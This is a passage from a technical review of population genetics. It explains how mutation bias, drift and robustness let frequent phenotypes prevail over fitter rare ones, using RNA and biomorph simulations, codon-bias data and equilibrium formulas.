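For B = 4 and K = 2, the common variant lasts about six times as long as it took to arise. For B = 10,000 and K = 20, it lasts more than 500 times as long. The next table shows the expected state of many such populations after different lengths of time. Each population has 1,000 individuals and the selection coefficients from the first two cases above. The fitter variant arises at a rate of 10⁻⁷ in the first case and 10⁻⁹ in the second.

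| Generations | B = 4, K = 2: old type, common, fitter | B = 10,000, K = 20: old type, common, fitter |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31%, 41%, 28% | 0%, 98%, 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0%, 11%, 89% | 0%, 85%, 15% |
| 10,000,000 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 19%, 81% |

In both cases the fitter variant eventually prevails because the reverse step is harmful and almost never fixes, so mutation bias only delays this outcome. The common variant never has much of a lead with the smaller bias, but it dominates for millions of generations with the larger one.

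If the benefits of the two mutations are additive, the population can instead keep the first and gain the second. In the case with B = 4, the second mutation follows about 260,000 generations later.

The outcome is very different under reciprocal sign epistasis, where the population has to lose the common variant before it can gain from the fitter one. Stoltzfus and Yampolsky call their two outcomes "peaks", meaning that any single mutation away from either one reduces fitness. Reverting to the old type lowers fitness by about 1%, and in a population of 1,000 such a mutation has a fixation probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The reversion doesn't have to fix, because one of the few reverted individuals may acquire the better mutation before its line dies out. If reversion also happens at a rate of 10⁻⁷, even this route takes around 50 billion generations, compared with about 500,000 when a direct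 mutation is available, so the first fixation is effectively permanent.

Stoltzfus recounts that the geneticist Jack King described such a case in 1971. Six triplets of the genetic code stand for the amino acid serine and only one for methionine. King reasoned that if either amino acid would improve a protein at a given position, serine is about six times as likely to become fixed there, and after that a change to methionine may no longer be an advantage.

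Stoltzfus extended the question to longer sequences of steps by simulating a protein's evolution in an NK model, which lets the researcher set how strongly the effect of each position depends on the others. Mutation favoured the DNA letters G and C, and every step increased fitness. The protein still reached the single best sequence when positions acted independently, but when they interacted it ended at one of many local peaks, with more of the amino acids that G and C encode. A modest bias, within the range inferred from real genomes, was enough to shift its composition substantially.

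All these calculations also assume that the selection coefficients stay constant while the population waits. McCandlish and Stoltzfus cite the population geneticist John Gillespie, who doubted that they stay constant even for the time a single mutation takes to spread. Changing conditions can favour the common variant by leaving populations too little time to reach the fitter one. If the environment changed after 100,000 generations, only about 2% of the populations with B = 10,000 and K = 20 would have reached the fitter variant, although most would eventually reach it in a constant environment.

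## When phenotype frequencies differ by orders of magnitude

The two-variant model takes both mutation rates as given, but in a genotype-phenotype map these rates depend on which sequences the population carries. Schaper and Louis put whole maps into the Wright-Fisher model to find out how long a population takes to produce each phenotype, and whether a long delay lets a less fit alternative take over. They call it "arrival of the frequent" when a phenotype takes over because mutation produces it more often than a fitter one.

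### How long a phenotype takes to appear

Schaper and Louis gave every phenotype except the current one a fitness of zero to study the waiting times separately from adaptation. Mutants with a new phenotype then leave no offspring, and the population drifts among the sequences of its neutral set.

If NLμ is well above 1, individuals carry many different sequences. Their mutations are a fair sample of those available from the whole neutral set, so a share φ of them leads to the target phenotype. The population produces NLμφ target individuals per generation on average, and the chance that it produces none in T generations is e^(−NLμφT). This chance falls to one half at

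T = ln 2 / (NLμφ),

which is the median discovery time.

If NLμ is well below 1, nearly all individuals carry the same sequence. Mutations to that sequence usually can't produce a rare phenotype, so the population first has to drift to another sequence. Neutral mutants arise at a rate of NLμρ per generation, where ρ is the robustness of the present phenotype, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The population therefore moves to a new sequence at a rate of Lμρ per generation, regardless of population size.

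Each sequence has (K−1)L neighbours that differ by one letter. K here is the number of letters in the alphabet, which is 4 for RNA, and has nothing to do with the K in B/K. On average, (K−1)Lφ of these neighbours have the target phenotype. If this number is far below 1, it is also roughly the chance that a new sequence has any such neighbour at all. A population much larger than L usually stays on a sequence long enough to produce every neighbour, so it will find the target if it is there. The discovery rate is then Lμρ × (K−1)Lφ, and the median discovery time is

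T = ln 2 / (L(K−1)ρ × Lμφ).

This is the formula for diverse populations with N replaced by L(K−1)ρ, the number of neutral neighbours of a typical sequence. Extra individuals no longer speed up the search, because they all carry the same sequence and so have the same neighbours.

Both times are proportional to 1/φ, though for different reasons. In a diverse population, φ is the share of new mutants that have the target phenotype. In a uniform population, a smaller φ means the population has to visit more sequences before a mutation can produce the target.

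The formula for diverse populations also applies to uniform populations in two cases. If φ is above 1/((K−1)L), nearly every sequence has the target as a neighbour, so the population need not drift to find it. If N is much smaller than L, the population drifts to another sequence before it has tried most neighbours of the current one, so few of its mutants are repeats.

Uniformity therefore delays rare phenotypes more than common ones. In the opening example at the lower mutation rate, an average RNA sequence has three mutations leading to phenotype A, so the average wait for A stays at about 1,000 generations. Only about one sequence in 330 has a mutation leading to B, so the average wait for B rises from one million generations to about seven million if robustness is 0.5.

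### Two billion generations of RNA evolution

Schaper and Louis first tested the formulas on an artificial map that distributes 58 phenotypes at random over all sequences of 12 letters. With 1,000 individuals, the formulas matched the simulations when the population produced either 120 or 0.012 mutants per generation. At 1.2 mutants per generation, the formula for diverse populations fitted well once Schaper and Louis multiplied N by a single adjustable factor of about 0.1.

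The harder test used the map of 20-letter RNA, which has 11,219 structures. A population of 100 started on the third most common structure, in the connected group of 460 million sequences described earlier. The mutation rate was 10⁻⁵ per letter, so a new mutant arose about once every 50 generations. The simulations ran for two billion generations.

The most common alternatives appeared after about 1,000 generations. By the end, the population had still not found 3,705 (more than 42%) of the 8,638 structures that single mutations could reach. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take over 10¹³ generations. The rarest structures are hard to find because only one of the about 28 billion possible mutations in the whole group leads to each of them.

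A single adjustable factor again fitted the discovery times of all the structures, but it was lower than the theory for uniform populations implies. The 100 individuals searched about as fast as seven individuals with independently chosen sequences would have. The theory assumes that each neutral step brings a new set of neighbours, but similar RNA sequences tend to have similar neighbours, so the population must drift further to reach new ones. Structures with nearly the same φ also differed about tenfold in discovery time, which is small next to the ten orders of magnitude between the most common structures and the rarest.

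The missing structures are rare even as a group. According to the fitted formula, a structure with a median discovery time above two billion generations has a φ below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so all 3,705 together would account for less than one mutation in a thousand. As the two-variant model showed, many rare alternatives can together outweigh one common phenotype, but these structures are too few to do so.

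If the environment changes after a million generations, the fitted formula implies that the population will usually have found only structures produced by more than about one in 2,000 mutations. Selection may never act on a rarer structure, even if it is the fittest.

The simulations show how long a structure takes to appear in a population while selection favours nothing new. They do not show that a common structure would beat a fitter one, so Schaper and Louis also simulated direct competition between the two.

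### Where overall frequency is a poor guide

In the RNA test, most of the 2,580 structures with a φ of zero never appeared, although much rarer structures did. Four of the most common zero-φ structures arose through double mutations, which this population produced about once every 250,000 generations.

One reason φ can be zero even for a common structure is that a neutral set can consist of several groups that no neutral mutation connects. In RNA, a bonded pair may have C on one side and G on the other. Swapping the two letters preserves the structure, but changing only one breaks the bond. Sequences with C–G and G–C at that position may therefore belong to separate groups, with different structures one mutation away. Schaper (2012), in *On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution*, let populations evolve on two such groups of the same 12-letter structure. From generation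 100 to generation 10,000, about ten structures had turned up from only one of the two groups.

A phenotype's overall frequency does set an upper limit on φ. Every single-letter mutation is reversible, so the mutations leading into a phenotype cannot outnumber those leading out of it. If the target's neutral set is a million times smaller than the present one, at most one in a million mutations from the present set can produce the target. A rare phenotype is therefore reliably hard to find from a large neutral set. There is no corresponding lower limit, so a common phenotype can also be hard to find.

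The gap between φ and frequency is much wider in biomorphs, the stick figures introduced earlier. Martin and colleagues found that a single mutation to one starting drawing could produce only 261 others, so φ from that drawing was zero for 99.997% of all drawings. Each mutation changes a gene by only one unit, so many changes of shape need several mutations. Turning an upward line into a downward one, for instance, takes at least two.

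The two phenotypes themselves also give some information about φ. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested an upper limit of roughly 2^(−C) on the probability that one phenotype mutates into another. C is the estimated number of bits needed to describe the new phenotype given the old one. It is small if the new phenotype is simple or resembles the old one, and each additional bit halves the limit. The limit gave useful estimates in models of gene regulation, circadian rhythms, seal teeth and protein assembly, though perhaps not in a lattice model of protein folding. Actual probabilities can lie far below the limit, so it is better for ruling out frequent transitions than for identifying them.

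### Two contests between frequency and fitness

In their contest, Schaper and Louis used the 12-letter RNA example described earlier, in which mutation produces the frequent target about 45 times as often as the rare one (φ is 0.067 against 0.0015). The population had 1,000 individuals. The frequent structure had an advantage of 0.002, enough for a single mutant to fix about four times as often as a neutral one. They varied the mutation rate and the rare structure's advantage, which ranged from 0.002 to much larger values. Each run ended when either structure became fixed.

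The frequent structure was much more likely to win, even when the rare one was much fitter. Higher mutation rates made the rare structure more likely to appear at least once, but its fitness had almost no effect on whether it appeared. The frequent structure also appeared earlier and far more often. At high mutation rates, its greater robustness gave it a further advantage, an effect called survival of the flattest.

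The two-variant model already favours the frequent structure here. With exact fixation probabilities, it predicts that the rare structure wins in about 4% of populations if its advantage is twice its competitor's, and in 18% if it is ten times as large. To win half the time, the rare structure would need an advantage of about 10%, fifty times its competitor's. The simulations thus confirm the direction of the earlier result in a real map, and they suggest that B/K understates the effect. Schaper compared such simulations with Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's model and found that the bias is stronger when populations must drift to suitable sequences.

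In the biomorph contest mentioned earlier, Martin and colleagues used a population of 500 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001 per gene. φ was 0.0097 for the frequent drawing and 0.00019 for the rare one, a ratio of about 51, although the two drawings differ only about 16-fold in overall frequency. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of fitness values and counted a drawing as fixed once more than 70% of individuals had it.

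Across all fitness values, the rare drawing seldom appeared before the first fixation. It appeared slightly more often when the frequent drawing had an advantage of only 2%, the lowest value tested, because the frequent drawing then took longer to fix. When the rare drawing did appear, it had a good chance of fixing. Its chance of fixing first was therefore of the same order as its chance of appearing, and it depended less on the two fitness values than in Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's original calculations.

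The choice of numbers largely explains this result. A single mutant of the frequent drawing with a 2% advantage has a fixation probability of about 4%, and no mutant can exceed 100%, so selection can favour the rare drawing by a factor of at most about 25. Because the frequent drawing arises 51 times as often, the origin-fixation formula would let even an infinitely fit rare drawing win only a third of the time. This maximum is lower when the frequent drawing has a larger advantage. The contest illustrates the limit on selection well, but it could not have shown where fitness starts to prevail. The RNA contest is more informative about that threshold because the rare structure could in principle have won most of the time.

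Neither contest involved a difference in φ of many orders of magnitude. The claim that such differences can decide adaptive evolution rests on the contests and the discovery times together. If a fitter phenotype takes a million times longer to appear than a moderately fit one takes to fix, its fitness cannot affect which of them fixes first. This inference is sound for two particular phenotypes if neither is present at the start.

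### Bursts of the same mutant

A uniform population differs from the two-variant model in another way that favours frequent phenotypes. While the population stays on one sequence, it produces the same neighbours repeatedly, so a rare phenotype tends to arrive in bursts separated by long gaps rather than at a steady average rate. In *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects adaptation. They call a sequence a portal if a single mutation from it leads to the target phenotype.

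The size of a burst follows from two rates. Each of the N individuals turns into one particular neighbour with probability μ/(K−1), because the right letter has to mutate and it has K−1 letters to change into. The population as a whole thus produces that neighbour Nμ/(K−1) times per generation. It remains on its present sequence for 1/(Lμρ) generations on average. Multiplying the two gives the average number of copies of each neighbour,

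M = N / ((K−1)Lρ).

The mutation rate cancels out of the burst size, since faster mutation produces more copies per generation but also moves the population to a new sequence sooner. Bursts are larger in large populations. They are smaller for robust phenotypes because the population leaves each sequence more quickly.

Let π be the probability that a single mutant of the target phenotype becomes fixed. Once the population is on a portal, two events compete. Mutants that will succeed arise at the rate πNμ/(K−1), and the population drifts away from the portal at the rate Lμρ. The first of these rates is πM times the other, so the chance that the target becomes fixed before the population leaves is πM/(1 + πM), or

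1 / (1 + 1/(πM)).

This assumes that mutants are rare enough for each one's fate to be independent of the others. The formula agreed well with Schaper's simulations, which started on a portal. In populations of 100, which were larger than the sequence length of 12, starting on the portal always gave a better chance of fixation than starting with a single mutant. In populations of ten, the chance could be lower, because many populations drifted away from the portal before producing a single copy.

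The following table gives the results for M = 100 in a population large enough that selection outweighs drift:

| Advantage s | Chance that one mutant fixes | Chance that the phenotype fixes from one portal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% |
| 1 | 86% | 99% |

Raising the advantage from 1% to 10% makes a single mutant about nine times as likely to fix, but it raises the chance of fixation from a portal by less than half. For modest advantages π is about 2s, so πM reaches 2 when s equals 1/M, and the chance of fixation from a portal is already two thirds. Beyond that point most bursts lead to fixation, and a larger advantage mainly makes more of the later copies redundant. For a gene of 1,000 letters in a population of 100,000, Martin and colleagues put this threshold at an advantage of only about 1%.

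Above the threshold, the wait for a portal takes up most of the time to fixation, and extra fitness cannot shorten it. Martin and colleagues showed this with 1,000 individuals on the 12-letter RNA map, where M was about 78, by raising the advantage of a single target structure roughly a hundredfold. The average time to fixation fell by a factor of 62 when mutants arrived at a constant average rate, but by only 2.6 on the RNA map with the same average rate.

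Bursts had a large effect in these simulations. The researchers counted how often one structure arose in successive periods of 3,000 generations and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate. Only 0.18% of the periods had a count within one standard deviation of the Poisson average, although most should have. The count was lower in 73% of periods and higher in 27%.

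To find the cause of the bursts, they repeated the simulations on simplified maps. Scattering the phenotypes at random still produced bursts, because each sequence has only a limited number of neighbours. Restoring the real network of neutral mutations made little difference. Bursts became stronger when portals also clustered in one part of the network, as they do in RNA, because the population then produces the structure repeatedly while it is in that part and not at all elsewhere.

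In a contest between two phenotypes, bursts reduce the influence of fitness. The average-rate formula counts πM successful mutants per burst, but a phenotype needs to become fixed only once. If both phenotypes are rare enough to arrive in large bursts, and both have advantages well above 1/M, the outcome depends almost entirely on which portal the population reaches first. If the portals are equally scattered, the odds then approach B instead of B/K, as if every mutant survived. Martin and colleagues simulated such a contest on RNA with 500 individuals and a 32-fold difference in φ. The rare structure won more often as its advantage grew, but the increase was much weaker than the average-rate formula predicts.

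The effect is more moderate in the opening example. Almost every sequence can mutate to phenotype A, so A arrives at a steady rate. B arrives in bursts of about seven if robustness is 0.5, and only about half of these bursts lead to fixation. With portals scattered at random, the odds in favour of A rise from about 110 to 1 to roughly 200 to 1.

Bursts require a population that is fairly uniform and larger than the sequence length. Martin and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that vertebrate populations would be uniform enough for genes of up to 1,000 letters, but they consider this unlikely for microbes, whose populations are much larger. The prediction is therefore hard to test, since most evolution experiments use microbes. To get direct evidence, researchers would also have to record the genotype and phenotype of new mutants throughout a population, including the many that soon disappear.

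### Can populations find a way around?

All these contests use landscapes that favour a lasting win for the frequent phenotype. Only the starting phenotype and the two targets can survive, and no single mutation leads from the frequent target to the rare one. The simulations also stop after one adaptive step.

In nature, the winning phenotype may have many other viable phenotypes one mutation away, some of them fitter. In a 2022 study that Srivastava and colleagues review, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert assigned random fitness values to the phenotypes of three biologically realistic maps and chose random targets to be the fittest. They found that paths to the target on which no step lowers fitness were common, because drift through large neutral sets brings many phenotypes within reach. Redundancy, which makes some phenotypes so much more frequent than others, can therefore also make fitness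 landscapes easier to navigate. Louis also co-authored the work on the arrival of the frequent.

The objection is strong, as a simple formula shows. Srivastava and colleagues report that if fitness is random, a connected group of sequences bordering ε other phenotypes is a local peak with probability 1/(ε + 1), since it must be fitter than all of them. The starting group in the 20-letter RNA test borders 8,638 other structures, so it would be a peak in only about one in 8,600 random landscapes. The two-peak contests avoid this problem by making nearly all the neighbours lethal.

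Biomorphs are a more concrete example. Richard Dawkins once lost the genotype of an insect-shaped biomorph and had great trouble breeding it again. Martin and colleagues found that the shortest path from a dot to a similar beetle shape takes 13 mutations. If every mutation had to change the drawing, selection would have to favour a long series of intermediate shapes. Paths that include neutral mutations pass through far fewer of them, which makes it easier for every visible change to be an improvement.

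But a population may not follow a path that exists. In the RNA test, single mutations lead from the starting group to each of the 3,705 missing structures, and the population can reach the right sequence without losing fitness. It still failed to find them in two billion generations. Greenbury and colleagues excluded extremely long paths from their search, and their evolutionary simulations between pairs of functional RNAs suggest that populations often use the paths that remain. Srivastava and colleagues reported a less favourable result for biomorphs, where 68% of simulated adaptive walks ended on a local peak and the other 32% were still wandering through large neutral sets after a million steps. Even when similar drawings had similar fitness and paths to the target were common, very few populations reached it.

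Navigability is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that populations get stuck on frequent phenotypes than against the claim that they fail to find rare ones. How much fitness a population loses by missing the rare ones depends on how fitness is distributed. If fitness is assigned to structures at random, the loss may be small. If a population has time to try only 100 of the 8,638 neighbouring structures, mostly common ones, the chance that none of them is fitter than its present structure is only 1 in 101, and the best of the 100 will on average be fitter than about 99% of all structures. The loss is much greater if only one rare structure can perform the required function, because no common structure can replace it.

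## The view that the number of genotypes counts at equilibrium

In the models so far, a frequent phenotype prevails because it arises before a fitter one. A third account assumes instead that both phenotypes have arisen many times and that drift occasionally fixes a harmful mutation. The population therefore never settles permanently on the fittest genotype. It keeps moving among genotypes of similar fitness, and in the long run it spends more time on phenotypes that more genotypes produce. This account requires small populations and weak selection, whereas the earlier models do not.

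### Synonymous codons

The best-known example is the uneven use of synonymous codons. Most amino acids have several codons, or base triplets, and swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged, yet cells use some more than others. Bulmer (1991), in *The selection-mutation-drift theory of synonymous codon usage*, attributed this bias in single-celled organisms to a balance between selection and mutation in a finite population. Selection favours the codons that a cell translates most efficiently, but mutation keeps producing the others and drift lets some of them spread. The bias is stronger in highly expressed genes, from which a cell makes large amounts of protein, because, Bulmer argued, selection for efficiency is stronger there.

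Lynch (2022), in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, gives the calculation for a single site with a favoured and a disfavoured variant. If mutants are rare, nearly all individuals have the same variant at any given time. Over a long period, the population must switch to the favoured variant as often as it switches back. The long-run odds for the favoured variant are therefore

(μ₊/μ₋) × e^(2Ns),

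where μ₊ is the mutation rate towards it, μ₋ is the rate away from it, and N is the effective population size.

Selection between synonymous codons can be extraordinarily weak. Hartl, Moriyama and Sawyer (1994), in *Selection intensity for codon bias*, estimated a selection coefficient of about 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ against disfavoured codons in one gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. With this value, the formula gives the following shares of sites with the favoured codon:

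| Effective population size | Equal mutation rates | Mutation away from the favoured codon three times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 54% | 28% |
| 100 million | 81% | 59% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the smallest population, a threefold mutation bias makes the disfavoured codon more common than the favoured one, even though selection constantly acts against it. The result doesn't require a perfectly uniform population. McVean and Charlesworth found in *A population genetic model for the evolution of synonymous codon usage* that the earlier models accurately predict the codon bias of a randomly chosen sequence, however much variation the population contains.

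### The long-run share of a phenotype

The same reasoning applies to a whole genotype-phenotype map. Suppose that mutants are rare and that mutation between any two neighbouring genotypes is equally likely in both directions. The population moves from genotype i to genotype j at a rate of Nμ times the fixation probability of a single j mutant. At equilibrium, moves from i to j are as common as moves from j to i, a condition that physicists call detailed balance. The mutation rates then cancel. If p is the long-run share of time that the population spends on a genotype, and s is the logarithm of the fitness ratio wⱼ/wᵢ, the result is

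pⱼ/pᵢ = P(s)/P(−s) = e^(2(N−1)s) = (wⱼ/wᵢ)^(2(N−1)).

The second step uses the fixation formula given at the start for the Wright-Fisher model. The exponent is 2(N − 1), which is almost 2N unless the population is tiny. In a population of 1,000, a mutant with an advantage of 0.1% is 7.4 times as likely to fix as one with a disadvantage of 0.1%, so the population spends 7.4 times as long on the fitter of two genotypes that differ by 0.1%.

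All genotypes in a neutral set have the same fitness. A phenotype with G genotypes therefore has a long-run share proportional to

G × w^(2(N−1)).

Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived this distribution for the Moran model, where the exponent is N − 1. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, proved that detailed balance always leads to a power of fitness. Under detailed balance, if the population favours genotype j over i by one factor and k over j by another, it must favour k over i by the product of the two. Only a power of the fitness ratio has this property. The Wright-Fisher model satisfies detailed balance only approximately, but their numerical calculations show that the exponent stays within 5% of 2(N − 1) even if one genotype is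 ten times as fit as the other.

Phenotype A is thus more common than a fitter phenotype B in the long run if

ln(G_A/G_B) > 2(N − 1) × ln(w_B/w_A).

The table shows the largest gap in log fitness that a given frequency ratio can offset. A small gap roughly equals the proportional difference in fitness, so a gap of 0.01 is a difference of about 1%.

| Frequency ratio | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
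|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.0035 | 0.0000035 |
| 1 million | 0.070 | 0.0069 | 0.0000069 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.000058 |

The fitness difference that a ratio of genotype numbers can offset is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, so squaring the ratio only doubles the difference. Even the fifty orders of magnitude estimated for RNA of 100 letters offset a fitness difference of only about 6% in a population of 1,000. In the Moran model, these differences are about twice as large because the exponent is half as large.

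When a population's size changes, N in these formulas is an effective size. Manhart and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this is the harmonic mean of the population's sizes if they fluctuate faster than mutations fix. A population that alternates that quickly between 100 and 10,000 individuals behaves like a constant population of about 198, so regular crashes give phenotype frequency much more influence than it would have in a constant population of the average size.

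When phenotypes are equally fit, the frequency ratio determines how often each occurs at equilibrium, whatever the population size. In an example from Lynch, two sites can each add one unit to a trait whose optimum is 1.5 units. Values of 1 and 2 are equally far from the optimum and so equally fit, but two genotypes produce the value 1 and only one produces the value 2. With unbiased mutation, even an enormous population spends two thirds of its time at the value 1.

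The order in which phenotypes appear depends on φ, but each phenotype's share at equilibrium depends only on its total number of genotypes. This is true even of a phenotype with a φ of zero, as long as some chain of mutations leads to it.

The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which describes how often a physical system is in each of its states at a given temperature. Log fitness takes the place of negative energy, and 1/(2N) takes the place of temperature, a measure of random fluctuation for which noise in SGD is the obvious candidate in neural networks. In 1988, Yoh Iwasa used this analogy to define free fitness, the counterpart of free energy in physics. For a single phenotype, it amounts to

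ln w + ln G / (2(N − 1)),

and the phenotype with the highest value has the largest long-run share. For a collection of evolving populations, free fitness is the average log fitness plus a term that grows as the populations spread over more genotypes. It rises over time and reaches its maximum at equilibrium, even though the average fitness may fall on the way.

### How far drift lets adaptation go

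The number of genotypes can also keep a population away from a phenotype that selection favours at every step. Lynch considers a trait that depends on many equivalent sites, each with a better and a worse variant. With four sites, only one of the 16 genotypes has the better variant at all four, while six have it at exactly two. Mutation therefore tends to move the population towards intermediate values even if mutation at each site is unbiased.

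With more sites, the pull becomes very strong. Suppose that there are 100 sites, each better variant raises fitness by 0.1%, and mutation is equally frequent in both directions. The equilibrium formula gives these results:

| Population size | Average number of better variants | Chance of having all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 88 | about 3 in a million |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically certain |

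In the population of 1,000, the perfect genotype is about 25 billion times as likely as any particular genotype with 88 better variants. But there are about 10¹⁵ such genotypes, so the population is far more likely to have one of them than the perfect one.

Selection can improve a trait only until any further improvement would have an advantage of around 1/(2N) or less, which is too small to outweigh drift. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Species under identical selection should therefore differ in how refined their traits are, depending on their effective population sizes. Lynch puts these sizes between about 10⁴ and 10⁹ across all life.

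This requires many mutations with very small effects. Lynch cites estimates from natural populations of multicellular species in which 10% to 50% of mutations reduce fitness by less than 10⁻⁵. These estimates are inferred indirectly from how common different variants are, and Lynch acknowledges that the exact distribution of such small effects is unknown. Species with large populations may also be less well adapted than the formula predicts, because neighbouring sites on a chromosome are inherited together and selection at one interferes with selection at others. In Lynch's calculations, variants with an advantage of 10⁻⁵ should be nearly fixed in a population of more than 500,000 if the sites are independent. If the sites are completely linked, the great majority still have the worse variant.

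The number of possible sequences may explain why natural proteins are only slightly more stable than they need to be to fold, although engineers can often make them more stable. *Detecting Selection on Protein Stability through Statistical Mechanical Models of Folding* (Bastolla, 2014) models fitness as the share of time that a protein is correctly folded. Once a protein is folded nearly all the time, extra stability adds almost nothing to fitness, so among stable sequences, selection no longer favors the more stable ones. Most viable sequences are only just stable enough, so evolution usually ends up with one of these. Larger populations evolve higher stability, but only until fitness levels off. Bastolla cautions that stability alone is a poor approximation of what selection acts on, since a protein also has to move and bind to other molecules correctly.

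### Equilibrium and order of arrival

A given frequency ratio can overcome a much larger fitness difference when the outcome depends on which phenotype arrives first than it can at equilibrium. Suppose one phenotype raises reproduction by 1% and another doubles it, but mutation produces the less fit phenotype a million times as often. If mutants are rare and neither phenotype is present at the start, the odds are about 25,000 to 1 that the less fit one fixes first. Population size hardly affects these odds as long as Ns is well above 1. At equilibrium, the same ratio could offset only about a hundredth of the difference in log fitness between the two phenotypes in a population of 1,000, and about a hundred-thousandth in a population of a million.

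The two accounts give opposite predictions for the opening example. Suppose phenotype A has a thousand times as many genotypes as phenotype B, matching the ratio of their mutation probabilities. A fixes first in about 99% of populations. But B's fitness is 1.10 and A's is 1.01, a difference of 0.085 in log fitness, which is about 25 times what a thousandfold ratio of genotypes can offset in a population of 1,000. At equilibrium, the population would have phenotype B almost all the time, with odds of about 10⁷¹ to 1. A would be more common at equilibrium only in populations of about 40 individuals or fewer.

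Both predictions can be right for the same population at different times. The earlier table for two variants with advantages of 0.5% and 10% shows the transition from the first to the second. If a phenotype dominates only because it arose first, a fitter one eventually replaces it, provided the population can still move to the fitter one and selection stays constant. A phenotype that dominates at equilibrium, however, keeps its share indefinitely.

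The two accounts also differ in the kinds of mutations that fix. When the outcome depends on which phenotype arises first, the mutations that fix are beneficial, because selection spreads the frequent phenotype only if it is fitter than the old one. Sella and Hirsh point out that at equilibrium, harmful mutations fix as often as beneficial ones, because every type of change is as common as its reverse. They note that this contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory, which attributes much of molecular evolution to mutations with very small effects. In principle, researchers could tell the accounts apart this way, because a long series of mostly beneficial changes would show that a population had not yet reached equilibrium.

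### Large populations with high mutation rates

The equilibrium formula fails when mutations are frequent. Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, tested it in Wright-Fisher simulations with 1,000 individuals and DNA sequences of ten letters. It worked well at mutation rates far below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per letter. At higher rates it became less accurate, and at very high rates the sequences approached the distribution expected without selection, because most individuals were new mutants on which selection had not yet acted. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane thought this kind of mutation pressure was too rare to matter.

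At mutation rates that are high but do not overwhelm selection, frequent phenotypes can benefit from their robustness. Let U = Lμ be the average number of new mutations per offspring, and let ρ be the robustness of the phenotype. If each mutation independently preserves the phenotype with probability ρ, an offspring keeps it with probability e^(−U(1−ρ)). Suppose that mutants without the phenotype soon die out. The number of individuals that have the phenotype then grows in each generation by a factor of

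w × e^(−U(1−ρ))

relative to the rest of the population. A robust phenotype A outgrows a fitter but less robust phenotype B if

ln(w_B/w_A) < U(ρ_A − ρ_B).

Claus Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after observing it in self-replicating computer programs. The winner has lower fitness but occupies a flatter part of the fitness landscape, where mutations do less damage. The condition does not include the population size N, but N must be large enough for selection to act on the difference in robustness. This difference changes fitness by U(ρ_A − ρ_B), so NU(ρ_A − ρ_B) must be well above 1.

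Robustness can differ by at most 1, so a phenotype can win in this way only if the fitness gap is smaller than U. In the opening example at the higher mutation rate, U is 0.1 and the gap in log fitness is 0.085, so A could win only if its robustness were higher by more than 0.85. At the lower mutation rate, U is 0.0001, and even the largest possible difference in robustness would be far too small.

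Selection for robustness also occurs within a single neutral set. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) showed that a population drifting among equally fit genotypes can concentrate on those with many neutral neighbours, because more of their offspring keep the phenotype. The average number of neutral neighbours then equals the largest eigenvalue of the set's adjacency matrix, the table of which genotypes are one mutation apart.

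For example, in a network of five genotypes, one central genotype has the other four as neutral neighbours, and each of those has only the central one. The plain average is 1.6 neutral neighbours per genotype, while the largest eigenvalue is 2. When the supply of mutations is large, a third of the population has the central genotype instead of a fifth, which raises the average number of neutral neighbours to 2. According to *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007), this requires the number of new mutants per generation to be well above 1. If it is well below 1, the population wanders over the network and spends equal time on every genotype, so the plain average applies.

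### What a huge frequency ratio adds to robustness

Frequent phenotypes tend to be robust, but robustness grows only with the logarithm of frequency. Martin and colleagues found this relationship in biomorphs and noted that it resembles the pattern in molecular maps. They explained it with a model that divides the genotype into constrained positions, which must stay the same to preserve the phenotype, and unconstrained positions, which can change freely.

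In sequences written in a four-letter alphabet, a phenotype with u unconstrained positions has 4^u genotypes. A mutation preserves the phenotype if it hits one of these positions, so robustness, the fraction of mutations that preserve the phenotype, is u/L for a sequence of length L. A phenotype with a million times as many genotypes as another has only about ten more unconstrained positions, since 4¹⁰ is about a million. In a sequence of length 100, this raises robustness by about 0.1.

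Inserting this into the condition for survival of the flattest makes the sequence length cancel out:

ln(w_B/w_A) < μ × log₄(G_A/G_B).

Each additional unconstrained position leaves one fewer site where a mutation could destroy the phenotype, which is equivalent to a fitness advantage of μ, the mutation rate per site. A millionfold frequency ratio corresponds to about ten such positions, so it can offset a fitness difference of about 10μ. This is 1% when μ is 10⁻³ and 0.001% when μ is 10⁻⁶.

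Drift and robustness both give frequent phenotypes an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. In this simple model, the two advantages are equal when Nμ is about 0.7. In larger populations or at higher mutation rates, robustness can offset a larger fitness disadvantage than the equilibrium formula for rare mutants implies. Real RNA fits the model less neatly because many positions are only partly constrained, but the model shows why an enormous neutral set brings only a modest gain.

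The contest that Schaper and Louis simulated fits this picture. They saw survival of the flattest only at higher mutation rates, and only when the rare structure's advantage was not too much larger than the frequent structure's. For example, if the frequent structure had an advantage of 0.002 and its robustness was higher by 0.2, it would need a mutation rate above about 0.0008 per letter to overcome a competitor with an advantage of 0.004.

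### Whether populations reach equilibrium

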